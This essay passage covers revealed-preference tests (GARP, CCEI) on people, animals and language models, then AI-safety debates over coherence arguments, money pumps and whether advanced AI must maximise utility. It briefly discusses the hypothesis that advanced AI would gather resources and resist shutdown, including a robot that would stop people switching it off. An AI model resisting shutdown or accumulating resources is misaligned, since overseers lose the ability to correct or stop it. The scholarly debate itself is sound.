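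Deliberate choice can also look random. Alchian noted that people who study the same evidence carefully often reach different conclusions, and that their combined actions may look exactly like a set of random ones. A disorderly market is therefore not evidence that its members lack a purpose. Sunder reports that some experimental asset markets reach the same equilibrium whether traders calculate probabilities correctly or use crude, biased rules of thumb, so a market's final prices may not show how competently its members think.

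To find out whether a trader has a purpose, one has to follow that trader and change what it stands to gain. In Sunder's market, where recent trades have taken place at around $84, a random buyer who values a unit at $150 will offer more than $84 on 44% of its turns, however often it sees others pay less. A person would soon stop doing that, and so would Wright and Wellman's learning programs. The random buyer shows its lack of purpose by bidding the same way even when a better price is available. Randomness in its individual steps wouldn't be enough to show this, since some bacteria find food by turning at random and turning less often while conditions improve.

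## Can choices alone tell a maximiser from a random chooser?

Becker's random shoppers match a maximiser only on average, so any difference should show up in an individual shopper's purchases. A shopper who ranks baskets and always buys the best one she can afford should never contradict that ranking, however often prices change, while one who picks at random will eventually make purchases that contradict each other. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson began to work out how to detect such contradictions from purchases alone, and economists have since run the resulting test on students, children, supermarket customers and language models.

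### What purchases reveal

Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on oranges and pears on each of two days. On Monday an orange costs $1 and a pear $2, so x oranges and y pears use up the money when x + 2y = 12. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the budget line becomes 2x + y = 12. The two lines cross at 4 oranges and 4 pears.

On Monday she buys 2 oranges and 5 pears. She could have had 5 oranges and 2 pears for $9. If she buys what she ranks highest, and always prefers more fruit to less, she must strictly prefer the basket she bought. On Tuesday she spends her $12 on 5 oranges and 2 pears, when 2 oranges and 5 pears would have cost $9. She now seems to strictly prefer the other basket, and no ranking allows both preferences.

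Economists call one bundle "revealed preferred" to another if the shopper chose it when she could have afforded the other, and strictly so if the other was cheaper. If she bought A when she could afford B, and B when she could afford C, then A is also revealed preferred to C, even if she never had the chance to choose between them. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is the condition that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through such a chain, she never bought B when A was cheaper.

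Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if it fits a continuous, increasing and concave utility function, meaning that every chosen bundle has at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could have afforded. (The function has to be increasing, because someone indifferent between all baskets could buy anything without contradiction.)

We can see how such a function comes about by giving the shopper better-behaved purchases. Say she buys 8 oranges and 2 pears on Monday, and 2 oranges and 8 pears on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $18 on the other day, so neither is revealed preferred to the other. Let the utility of any basket be its cost at Monday's prices or its cost at Tuesday's prices, whichever is smaller:

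U(x, y) = min(x + 2y, 2x + y)

On Monday she can't afford anything that costs more than $12 at Monday's prices, so no affordable basket has a utility above 12, and hers has exactly 12. The same goes for Tuesday. So her purchases maximise this function, and many other functions fit the two purchases equally well. The construction is similar for longer lists, with a weight and a constant for each day.

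### Grading near-misses

One slip in fifty purchases is enough to fail GARP, so economists usually also report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. To calculate it, they count a basket as affordable on a given day only if it would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent that day. Lowering e removes revealed preferences, and so removes contradictions between them. The CCEI is the highest e, between 0 and 1, below which there are no contradictions.

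Our first shopper had $12 to spend and passed over $9 baskets, so her CCEI is 9/12, or 0.75. One interpretation is that her inconsistency wasted up to a quarter of her money. If she had instead bought 3.8 oranges and 4.1 pears on Monday (suppose the shop sells fractions), that basket would have cost $11.70 on Tuesday, and her CCEI would be 0.975. Breaking any one link in the chain removes the contradiction, so the index depends on the link that breaks most easily.

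Another limitation of the CCEI is that it can equal 1 even when GARP fails, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. Someone who buys 4 of each fruit on Monday, then 5 oranges and 2 pears on Tuesday, has contradicted herself. But the Monday basket costs exactly $12 on Tuesday, so the slightest reduction in e removes the contradiction.

Researchers have not agreed on how high a score must be. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, and *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reports that he admitted his reasons were mainly sentimental.

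### How easily random choosers pass

Suppose the shopper picks a point on each line at random, with every point equally likely. Her Monday basket can be part of a contradiction only if it would have cost less than $12 on Tuesday, which means it has fewer than 4 oranges. Such baskets make up one third of Monday's line. Likewise, her Tuesday basket must come from the third of Tuesday's line with fewer than 4 pears. Both happen with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so she passes GARP eight times in nine. If we require only a CCEI of at least 0.95, she passes 91% of the time.

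The power of a test is the probability that it detects a chooser who is not maximising. Here its power against uniform random choice is 11%. It would be zero if the budget lines didn't cross, because no two purchases could contradict each other. This is a problem with household data. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) note in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that annual budgets often provide a weak test because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

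Some tests on animals are weaker still. *GARP for Kids*, by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, describes experiments that raised the price of a food and adjusted each animal's budget so that it could still buy its old diet. After the change, 87% of rats and 81% of pigeons consumed less of that food. But an animal that pressed two levers at random for two weeks would divide its presses about evenly, and so would almost always pass this test too.

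In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed a remedy based on Becker's random shopper, which was to simulate many random choosers on the budgets that the real subjects faced and count how many fail. The simplest way to make more of them fail is to ask for more choices. If our random shopper faces each of the two budgets n times, she contradicts herself when at least one Monday pick and at least one Tuesday pick land in the dangerous third. The test's power, which is the probability that she fails, is therefore (1 − (2/3)^n)².

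| Times she faces each budget | Total choices | Probability of violating GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% |
| 5 | 10 | 75% |
| 10 | 20 | 97% |
| 25 | 50 | Over 99.9% |

Choi, Fisman and colleagues, in *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, simulated 25,000 random choosers on 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 randomly drawn budgets, and the scores fell as the number of budgets grew. They concluded that a random chooser was very likely to pass the test with as few decisions as most earlier experiments had collected. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper who passes the test with ten purchases to a student who guesses the answers in a ten-question multiple-choice exam.

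Uniform random choice may be the wrong comparison, though, because real people rarely spread their choices evenly along a budget line. Andreoni and colleagues also build synthetic subjects by drawing each choice at random from the ones real subjects made on that budget. Suppose one person buys 2 oranges and 5 pears on Monday and 2 oranges and 8 pears on Tuesday, while another buys 8 oranges and 2 pears on Monday and 5 oranges and 2 pears on Tuesday. Each person's choices are consistent, but one of the four ways of pairing a Monday basket with a Tuesday basket produces a contradiction, so the power is 25%. If both people had kept to the outer parts of the budget lines, the power would have been zero. Bronars's method gives the same answer in both cases.

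### Students, children and supermarket customers

In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) asked 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, to make 50 decisions each. In each round, a computer drew a budget line, and the subject clicked on a point that divided tokens between two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. At the end, subjects received 50 cents for each token that counted in one randomly chosen round.

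Most subjects scored close to 1, while most simulated random choosers on these budgets scored below 0.90, so random clicking can't explain the subjects' scores. The subjects were consistent in very different ways. One always divided the tokens almost equally, which guaranteed a payoff but ignored prices. Another nearly always spent the same amount of money on each account. A third put everything into the cheaper account when the prices were far apart and played safe when they were close. Expected utility theory can explain either of these last two habits alone but not the combination, which does fit a utility function that gives extra weight to disappointment. More than half of the subjects showed a significant aversion to disappointment.

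Harbaugh and colleagues tested 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 undergraduates. Each subject picked a bundle of bags of crisps and boxes of juice from each of 11 lists, and received one of the bundles they had picked. The table compares these results with the two experiments that Andreoni and colleagues analysed, in which subjects shared money with a partner or traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. The random choosers pick uniformly in the sharing and gambling tasks, but draw from the real subjects' choices in the snack task.

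| Task and subjects | Subjects with no violations | Random choosers with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing money, students | 91% | 25% |
| Gambling for gains | 56% | 9% |
| Snacks, age 7 | 26% | 2% |
| Snacks, age 11 | 62% | 2% |
| Snacks, undergraduates | 65% | 2% |

If we subtract the random choosers' pass rate from the subjects', the students who shared money and the undergraduates who chose snacks are almost level, at 66 and 63 percentage points. Without that subtraction, the students who shared money look far more consistent because their test was easier. The seven-year-olds get only 24 points, so they were clearly not choosing at random, but most of them did not fit a utility function either. The average CCEI barely differed with age, at 0.93 for the seven-year-olds and 0.94 for the undergraduates, although the children averaged 4.3 violations and the undergraduates 2.0.

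More demanding budgets lower the pass rate among adults too. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) gave subjects 50 decisions with three accounts instead of two. Only 16% were perfectly consistent, though 63% scored above 0.95. With three accounts, choices can run in a circle even if no two of them directly contradict each other, which can't happen with two accounts. But every subject who violated GARP also had at least one direct contradiction.

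These comparisons concern groups. To judge a single shopper, Cherchye and colleagues assume that the shopper chooses at random, and reject this only if the evidence is strong. They keep each budget the same but shuffle the proportions in which the shopper bought the goods, so that June's mix of bread and milk might go with March's prices. If the shopper's choices have nothing to do with prices, the real data should score no higher than the shuffled versions. In one invented example with nine purchases, the real CCEI is 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orderings do at least as well, which is enough to reject random choice at the 5% significance level but not at the 1% level.

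They applied the test to laboratory subjects who each made 50 choices about dividing money, and to the food purchases of 494 supermarket customers over 26 four-week periods. At the 1% level, they could reject random choice for 72% of the subjects who divided money between two people and 83% of those who divided it among three, but for only 10% of the supermarket customers. Yet the customers' median CCEI was 0.97, so for most individual customers even a high score is no evidence of maximising. At least some of the customers were probably responding to prices, since if all of them had chosen at random, the test would have rejected random choice for at most 1% of them on average.

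A stricter theory can be easier to support. Cherchye and colleagues also tested whether the customers maximised a utility that adds the value of their groceries to the money they had left over. The median score dropped to 0.84, but the share of customers for whom they could reject random choice rose from 10% to 24%. Random choosers find the stricter condition much harder to meet, so even a mediocre score can be evidence against random choice.

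### Tests on language models

Researchers can give a language model the same budget tasks in words. In 2023 Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model, to allocate money in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Andrews warns that these tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. He thinks the tests had enough power for Chen and colleagues' purposes, but richer tests would be more demanding, and it is easy to ask a language model hundreds of questions.

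Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with two large models and two small ones. Each model divided 100 points between two accounts in 25 rounds with different exchange rates, and the researchers ran the whole series 100 times. They then changed how they asked the questions. The average scores for the risk task were:

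| Model | One question at a time | All 25 questions in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

People average between 0.88 and 0.98 on comparable risk tasks, so the same small model can look as consistent as a person or much less consistent, depending on how the questions are laid out. The layout doesn't change the exchange rates or the rewards, so it gives a chooser with a stable ranking no reason to depart from it. But the drop doesn't prove that the small models lack a stable ranking. Wang and colleagues suggest that answering 25 questions at once may interfere with step-by-step reasoning, in which case the models might just be making more mistakes.

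Telling a model to play a role had no effect on its consistency in these experiments. It did often change what the same models did in games about dividing money, contributing to a common fund and taking risks. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models substantially less consistent. So it seems unwise to treat a consistency score from one prompt as a fixed property of a model.

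### What a perfect score leaves open

A program could get a perfect score on Wang and colleagues' task without reading the exchange rates. If it put 50 points into each account every time, it would spend half its budget on each good, which maximises √(xy). Nothing suggests that GPT-4o did this, but we couldn't tell from the score alone. One Berkeley subject nearly followed this rule. The subject who always divided the tokens equally would also pass, as would a household that always buys two boxes of cereal for every carton of milk.

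Whether habits like these count as random depends on the definition. The household always buys goods in the same proportions, so shuffling those proportions changes nothing, and Cherchye and colleagues' test can never distinguish the household from a random chooser. The 50–50 program changes its proportions when prices change, so it would count as random only if the test shuffled the shares of spending instead, a variant that Cherchye and colleagues mention.

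People can also choose consistently for reasons that have little to do with wanting the goods. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their snack experiment on economics faculty and graduate students, who knew the theory. Most chose only crisps or only juice, and explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they liked. They were pursuing a goal, but it wasn't the devotion to crisps or juice implied by the utility function that fits their choices. Even very drunk subjects were fairly consistent in an experiment that Andreoni and colleagues mention.

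Someone can pass GARP and still choose badly. Suppose two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and a token costs $2 in the first and $1 in the second. Someone who puts $100 into the first account has an even chance of 50 tokens, when the second would have given them an even chance of 100. But if they always put everything into the first account, whatever the prices, they never violate GARP, because their choices fit a utility function that counts only tokens in that account. When Dembo and colleagues also tested whether their subjects avoided plainly inferior gambles like this one, the share scoring above 0.95 fell from 63% to 28%. It fell to 16% when they required the choices to fit expected utility theory.

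So a high score on a powerful test supports the descriptive reading of "it maximises utility" and makes random choice an unlikely explanation. Support for the predictive reading has to come from new choices, and GARP may restrict these very little. If our shopper buys 2 oranges and 5 pears on Monday, GARP rules out a third of Tuesday's budget line, but if she buys 8 oranges and 2 pears, it rules out nothing. Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, GARP doesn't concern how the chooser decides, so a high score can't establish the causal reading. Andrews adds that consistency doesn't restrict the objective, so a perfectly consistent system could have a terrible one.

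### Maximisers who look inconsistent

A low score is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a shopper wants equal numbers of oranges and pears, so that 4 of each is her best basket on both days, but she slips slightly each time, equally often in either direction. She contradicts herself whenever she slips towards pears on Monday and towards oranges on Tuesday, which happens one time in four. A random shopper contradicts herself only one time in nine, so on these two budgets the pass-or-fail test rejects the careful shopper more often than the random one. The CCEI avoids this problem, because tiny slips leave the careful shopper's score close to 1.

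With larger slips, there is no sharp boundary between the two. Choi and colleagues also simulated subjects who want to maximise a utility function but make errors, and who make costly errors less often than cheap ones. The probability of choosing an option x is

P(x) = e^(γu(x)) / (sum of e^(γu) over all the options)

where u is utility and γ measures how sensitive the subject is to differences in it. At γ = 0 the choice is purely random, and as γ grows, the subject almost always picks the best option. If one option has a utility one unit higher than its only rival, the subject picks it 62% of the time when γ is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2.

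Language models choose their words by the same formula. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a numerical score, and a setting called temperature corresponds to 1/γ. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that choosing tokens this way is mathematically identical to adding random noise to each score and picking the highest total. A language model therefore has the form of a noisy maximiser. But this is true whatever the scores are, even if the model produces gibberish, so it doesn't show that the scores reflect a stable preference.

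Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments, each described by its expected return and risk, and to answer with a single token. The models almost always ranked the investments consistently and rejected any that were worse in every respect. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change its score, and adding an obviously inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These effects seldom reversed a clear preference, but they could change the choice when two options were nearly equal.

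People may also vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, repeatedly asked subjects to choose between the same two lotteries and paid them for only one randomly selected round. When the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, 90% of subjects changed at least one answer. Forgetfulness, errors or a shift in taste could explain that. But when subjects knew they would see the same question three times in a row, 71% still gave different answers. In some questions they could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once.

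Subjects varied their answers almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. Most of those who varied them in the consecutive rounds said afterwards that they had done it deliberately, and many described it as hedging or diversifying. Since only one round counted, choosing each lottery some of the time amounted to tossing a coin to choose between them.

Someone who maximises expected utility never gains from such a coin toss, because its expected utility is the average of the two lotteries' expected utilities, which can't exceed the higher of the two. But suppose a subject is unsure how to value the lotteries. From one point of view the first is worth $10 and the second $4, and from another these values are reversed. If she judges each option by its lowest value, each lottery is worth $4 to her. A coin toss between them is worth more than $4 from either point of view, so she prefers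 it to both. She is maximising the lowest value rather than expected utility, and her answers look random because randomising is her best option. This account fits the finding that subjects who varied their answers were also more likely to make the kind of choices Allais described.

Agranov and Ortoleva's interpretation assumes that tastes do not change between one question and the next. If tastes can change within seconds, a maximiser would also give different answers to the same question asked three times in a row, and Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their data can't rule this out. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the rival explanations for why people mix their choices. Some subjects did seem to benefit from mixing itself, or to be unable to rank the options, but ordinary variability in choice accounted for far more of the mixing than either.

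## Can any behaviour at all be described as maximising something?

The shopper who bought 2 oranges and 5 pears on Monday, then 5 oranges and 2 pears on Tuesday, failed GARP only because economists decide in advance what counts as an outcome. They treat the basket of fruit as the outcome, whatever the day, and assume that more fruit is always better. If she prefers pears on Mondays and oranges on Tuesdays, her choices are consistent, and a utility function that depends on the day fits both purchases. A utility function that depends on everything that has happened so far, including the chooser's own actions, can fit any behaviour.

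### A utility function for a twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact to criticise a common argument about advanced AI. The argument says that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to maximise expected utility, and so would pursue goals, perhaps in ways that harm people. Shah replied that we can describe any machine as maximising expected utility, so we can't predict how a machine will behave from that description alone.

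His proof is very short. A history is the complete sequence of what a system has observed and done up to some moment. Take any system, and suppose that its policy picks one action after each possible history. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks action a after history h, and 0 if it doesn't

The system earns 1 at every step, which is the most that anything could earn, so it maximises U.

Shah's example was a robot that just twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. Suppose it twitches left or right once a second, and its first five twitches are left, right, right, left, right. Under a function that gives 1 point for each second in which the twitch matches this sequence, the robot scores 5 out of 5, while a robot that always twitched left would score 2. Shah added that if the robot then breaks down, it must have been maximising a function that rewards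 breaking down at exactly that moment.

A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to guard its battery and to stop people from switching it off. The random robot does neither, although both robots maximise a utility function.

We can't use the function to predict anything we didn't put into it. If we have the list of digits, we can work out the sixth twitch without the function. If the generator is truly random, we can assign each twitch a utility of 1 after it happens, but that doesn't predict the twitch. Or we can give left and right the same utility, but then every sequence of twitches is optimal. So the robot maximises utility only in the descriptive sense.

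One commenter found a gap in the proof. Suppose the next digit is "left", and twitching left will tip the robot off a table and smash it, while twitching right would leave it free to follow its list for ten more seconds. The robot twitches left and gets 1. Twitching right would have got it 0 for that second and 10 over the next ten, so it doesn't maximise U. The proof can be repaired by keeping utility at 0 forever once the robot departs from the policy. Twitching right then gets it nothing, so left is best again. Shah agreed, and explained that he had assumed a robot that never stops, for which he thought either version works.

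### States and histories

The construction needs a utility function that can refer to histories and actions. With such a function, expected utility trivially fits any behaviour, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) treats as a known weakness. An obvious response is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this response in 2019. A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco has wasted $150 if she cares only about her location and her money. But if her utility depends on the history of her travels, she may have wanted a round trip. Similarly, Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes an imaginary airline boasting that it tricked a tourist into paying to fly to Paris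 and then home.

Restricting utility to states also rules out some ordinary goals. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether she has succeeded, because the records for earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah's is a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

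The restriction also excludes less than it seems to. If every state has the same utility, any behaviour is optimal. We can forbid such indifference, as economists do when they require utility to increase with the amount of fruit, but there is a second loophole. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older than when she left and remembers the journey, so strictly speaking she is in a different state. To show that her preferences are inconsistent, we have to decide that her age and memories don't count as differences. We must make that decision ourselves, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to whatever set of outcomes we choose.

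### How finely may we describe an outcome?

Philosophers were arguing about this question well before anyone applied it to robots. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses a case that John Broome published in 1991. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

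Maurice's preferences run in a circle, yet his reasons make sense. We can remove the circle by splitting "home" into two outcomes, staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one. From best to worst, he then ranks staying at home without being a coward, Rome, the mountains, and staying at home as a coward.

But anyone can use the same trick. Filipović invents an investor, Herb, who cares only about his returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, and then his preferences no longer form a circle either. If everyone may relabel outcomes this way, the requirement of transitivity rules nothing out. Broome called this the emptiness problem.

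Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may split the outcome, while Herb may not. Filipović objects that the rule doesn't resolve harder cases. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly for having declined the real ones. Whether he may split the outcome depends on whether it is rational to mind feeling silly, which is the kind of question the rule was meant to settle. Filipović is inclined to leave outcomes unsplit and accept that rationality requires transitive preferences in some kinds of decision but not in others.

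James Dreier proposed in 1996 that we ask Maurice what he cares about. If he minds turning down the mountains in particular, his preferences are rational, and if he hadn't noticed the circle, they are irrational. He can also compare mountaineering with "home when the alternative was Rome", though nobody could offer him that choice. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies with Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences because Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. In her case we need to split "Rome" according to the alternative, so the comparison that shows Maurice's preferences are rational doesn't show that hers are. Dreier could extend his test to every such pair, but then a rational person would have to consider a great many imaginary choices.

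These philosophers want to know which preferences are rational. Explaining behaviour requires only evidence that the extra detail in the outcome affects what the chooser does. Suppose a guide warns of avalanches, so that staying at home is now sensible rather than cowardly. If Maurice was avoiding cowardice, we would expect him to stay at home. We can't predict this from the label "home when the alternative is mountaineering", because it still applies after the warning.

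### The three-fruit money pump

The argument that Shah attacked starts with a trader who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and who will pay a cent each time to swap a fruit for one she prefers. If she starts with an apple, she will swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and end up three cents poorer. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

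The pump depends on several assumptions. The trader has to care about money and about which fruit she ends up with, rather than enjoying the trading. Her preferences have to stay the same throughout, and someone has to offer her the swaps. She also has to be short-sighted. If she knows that there will be three offers, and that the trading ends as soon as she refuses one, she can see that she would pay to swap the banana for an apple. So when she holds the cherry, she can either keep it or end up with an apple, and she prefers the cherry. She therefore makes the first swap and refuses the second, having paid one cent for a fruit she prefers to the one she had. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that are meant to work even on people who foresee the whole series of offers.

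The general argument, usually called the coherence argument, concerns dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the chooser cares about and worse in none. Paying three cents to get back one's own apple is an example. The first premise is that certain theorems show an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced machines will not follow dominated strategies. It follows that we will be able to represent such machines as maximising expected utility. Proponents often add that these machines will therefore pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

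Shah's robot shows that the last addition doesn't follow from the conclusion. We can represent the robot as maximising expected utility, and no one can use it as a money pump, but it doesn't gather anything or resist anyone.

### Do coherence theorems exist?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise instead. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he reviews the results people usually cite and finds that none of them supports it.

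| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that meet certain conditions fit expected utility | They have nothing to do with dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | People whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
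| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Policies that avoid domination are those that maximise expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Most of Thornley's case rests on completeness. He points out that people can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot we add a dollar to. But a collector who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar,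 which have different utilities.

There is a money pump for preferential gaps as well. The collector has the egg and a dollar. She has no preference between that and the album, so she may trade them for the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she may then trade the album for the egg, and she has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley's solution is for her never to choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she won't accept the egg alone. She never has to act against a preference, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own responses to them, no pump of this kind will work on her. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen (2023) developed a formal choice rule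 that gives the same protection.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the opposite view in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He thinks there are compelling money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, though the case for continuity is weaker. But his arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so if the collector's policy protects her, those arguments are in doubt too.

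Shah replied to Thornley that every theorem has assumptions, and that nobody lists them all when summarising one in English. He also produced a small theorem of his own. Suppose that, for any two situations, an agent would pay a definite amount of money to move from the first to the second, where a negative amount means the agent would have to be paid. Suppose also that no round trip makes the agent pay more than it receives. If it would pay a cent to swap an apple for a cherry and a cent to swap the cherry for a banana, it can't also be willing to swap the banana for the apple for free, because the round trip would cost it two cents. It must demand payment for the last swap, so its preferences don't run in a circle.

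Thornley accepted the theorem but denied that it supports the premise, because it only rules out circles, and an agent can avoid circles without maximising expected utility. Shah's set-up also assumes completeness from the start, since it gives the agent a price for every swap, and the collector has no single price at which she would exchange the egg for the album. So Thornley is right on the literal question. The two agreed that a theorem exists for agents with complete and transitive preferences, but they disagree about whether it was misleading to leave those conditions out. A critic of the essay thought it was not, and found completeness reasonable to expect.

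Thornley denies that an unexploitable agent must maximise expected utility, and Shah holds that everything does. Both are right, because they are talking about utility functions over different things. The collector has no utility function over eggs and albums, but Shah's construction would give her one over histories, which assigns 1 to whatever she does. Neither claim helps predict her next choice.

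### Shorter descriptions

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's proof that we can describe anything as a maximiser, but objected that this is only sometimes a good way to predict what it will do. For example, we can predict a chess program's next move better by asking which move would win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez suggested that a system seems goal-directed to us when treating it as a maximiser is our best way of predicting it.

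He also proposed measuring the length of the shortest computer program that predicts the behaviour. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 random twitches. A program that lists them needs about 1,000 binary digits. A program that treats the robot as a maximiser needs the same 1,000 digits inside its utility function, plus a model of the world and a procedure for finding the best action, and it predicts no better. For the bird in winter, the utility function "survival has utility 1 and starvation 0" is short and still applies in weather the bird has never met. Researchers have since developed formal measures that penalise contrived utility functions.

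Shah objected that some of his relatives treat their laptops as if the machines had goals, because they have no better way of predicting them, and that nobody should conclude from this that the laptops will take over the world. This objection counts against the first measure, which depends on what the observer knows. It is weaker against the second, which depends on the observer only through the choice of programming language, which changes the description's length by at most a fixed amount. But a short description in terms of utility shows only that the predictive reading works, since a bird with a switch that responds to its fat reserves would get the same short description as a bird that dreads starving.

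### A pressure towards coherence

Grace thinks Shah's argument holds coherence to too high a standard, because coherence can make some behaviour more likely even if it excludes none. Finding a utility function that fits a creature's behaviour also doesn't show that the creature is coherent, because that depends on what it actually wants and believes. Her example is a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. Some utility function makes every twitch optimal, but if the twitching frustrates Alex's desires, and Alex can notice this and change, then it has a reason to behave differently.

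Her other example is a program that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 for a membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes classes he can't attend. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals, but if it was built to value memberships, extras and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting something it values. The program, its makers and its users then all have a reason to correct it. Grace adds that coherent systems may have a competitive advantage.

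She expects these corrections to make systems more goal-directed, because a system that sometimes pushes for a result and sometimes against it achieves less than one that does either consistently. Someone who values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure in that range, rather than come to want one exact sequence of red and blue balls.

Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still make the choices Allais described, even though the pressure could have acted on them for hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may not apply at all to a system without preferences. The summary she wrote after the discussion, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), therefore claims only that there is some pressure, and only on systems that are already slightly goal-directed. Shah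 approved the summary and accepted that coherence arguments can explain how a system with weak goals develops strong ones, but he still saw no proof that an intelligent system must have even weak goals to begin with.

Ngo made a more basic objection in a comment on Grace's essay. He compared expected utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies when the points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, but we couldn't apply them to a human body without first knowing what a person's health points are. Similarly, Ngo doesn't know what it means for a real system to maximise expected utility. If we infer the system's preferences from its behaviour, Shah's construction applies again, and Grace hasn't said how else to find them.

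Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theory of health points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought it would be useless for designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues. This seems a fair limit on Grace's argument. If a programmer gave the gym program explicit weights for money and morning classes, we can read them in the code and see that they conflict. We can't do that for Alex until we know which parts of a twitching creature count as its preferences.

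### What training and evolution reward

Several years after Shah's essay appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings had done much to spread the coherence argument, commented that Shah had missed its point. Yudkowsky was thinking of the processes that produce agents. Reinforcement learning usually scores a program on what happens later, so a program that keeps giving up resources to trade in circles scores poorly. Natural selection does much the same to animals. One can always imagine a creature with an overwhelming desire to trade fruit in circles, but training or evolution would eliminate it. He argued that this is why animals mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want.

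One commenter in the same discussion split the argument into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in the ways that worry people, such as gathering resources. Coherence belongs to the second claim, while Yudkowsky's remarks about training give a reason to believe the first. The commenter thought this reason was a good one, and expected powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes, but insisted that it was a separate argument that needed its own defence.

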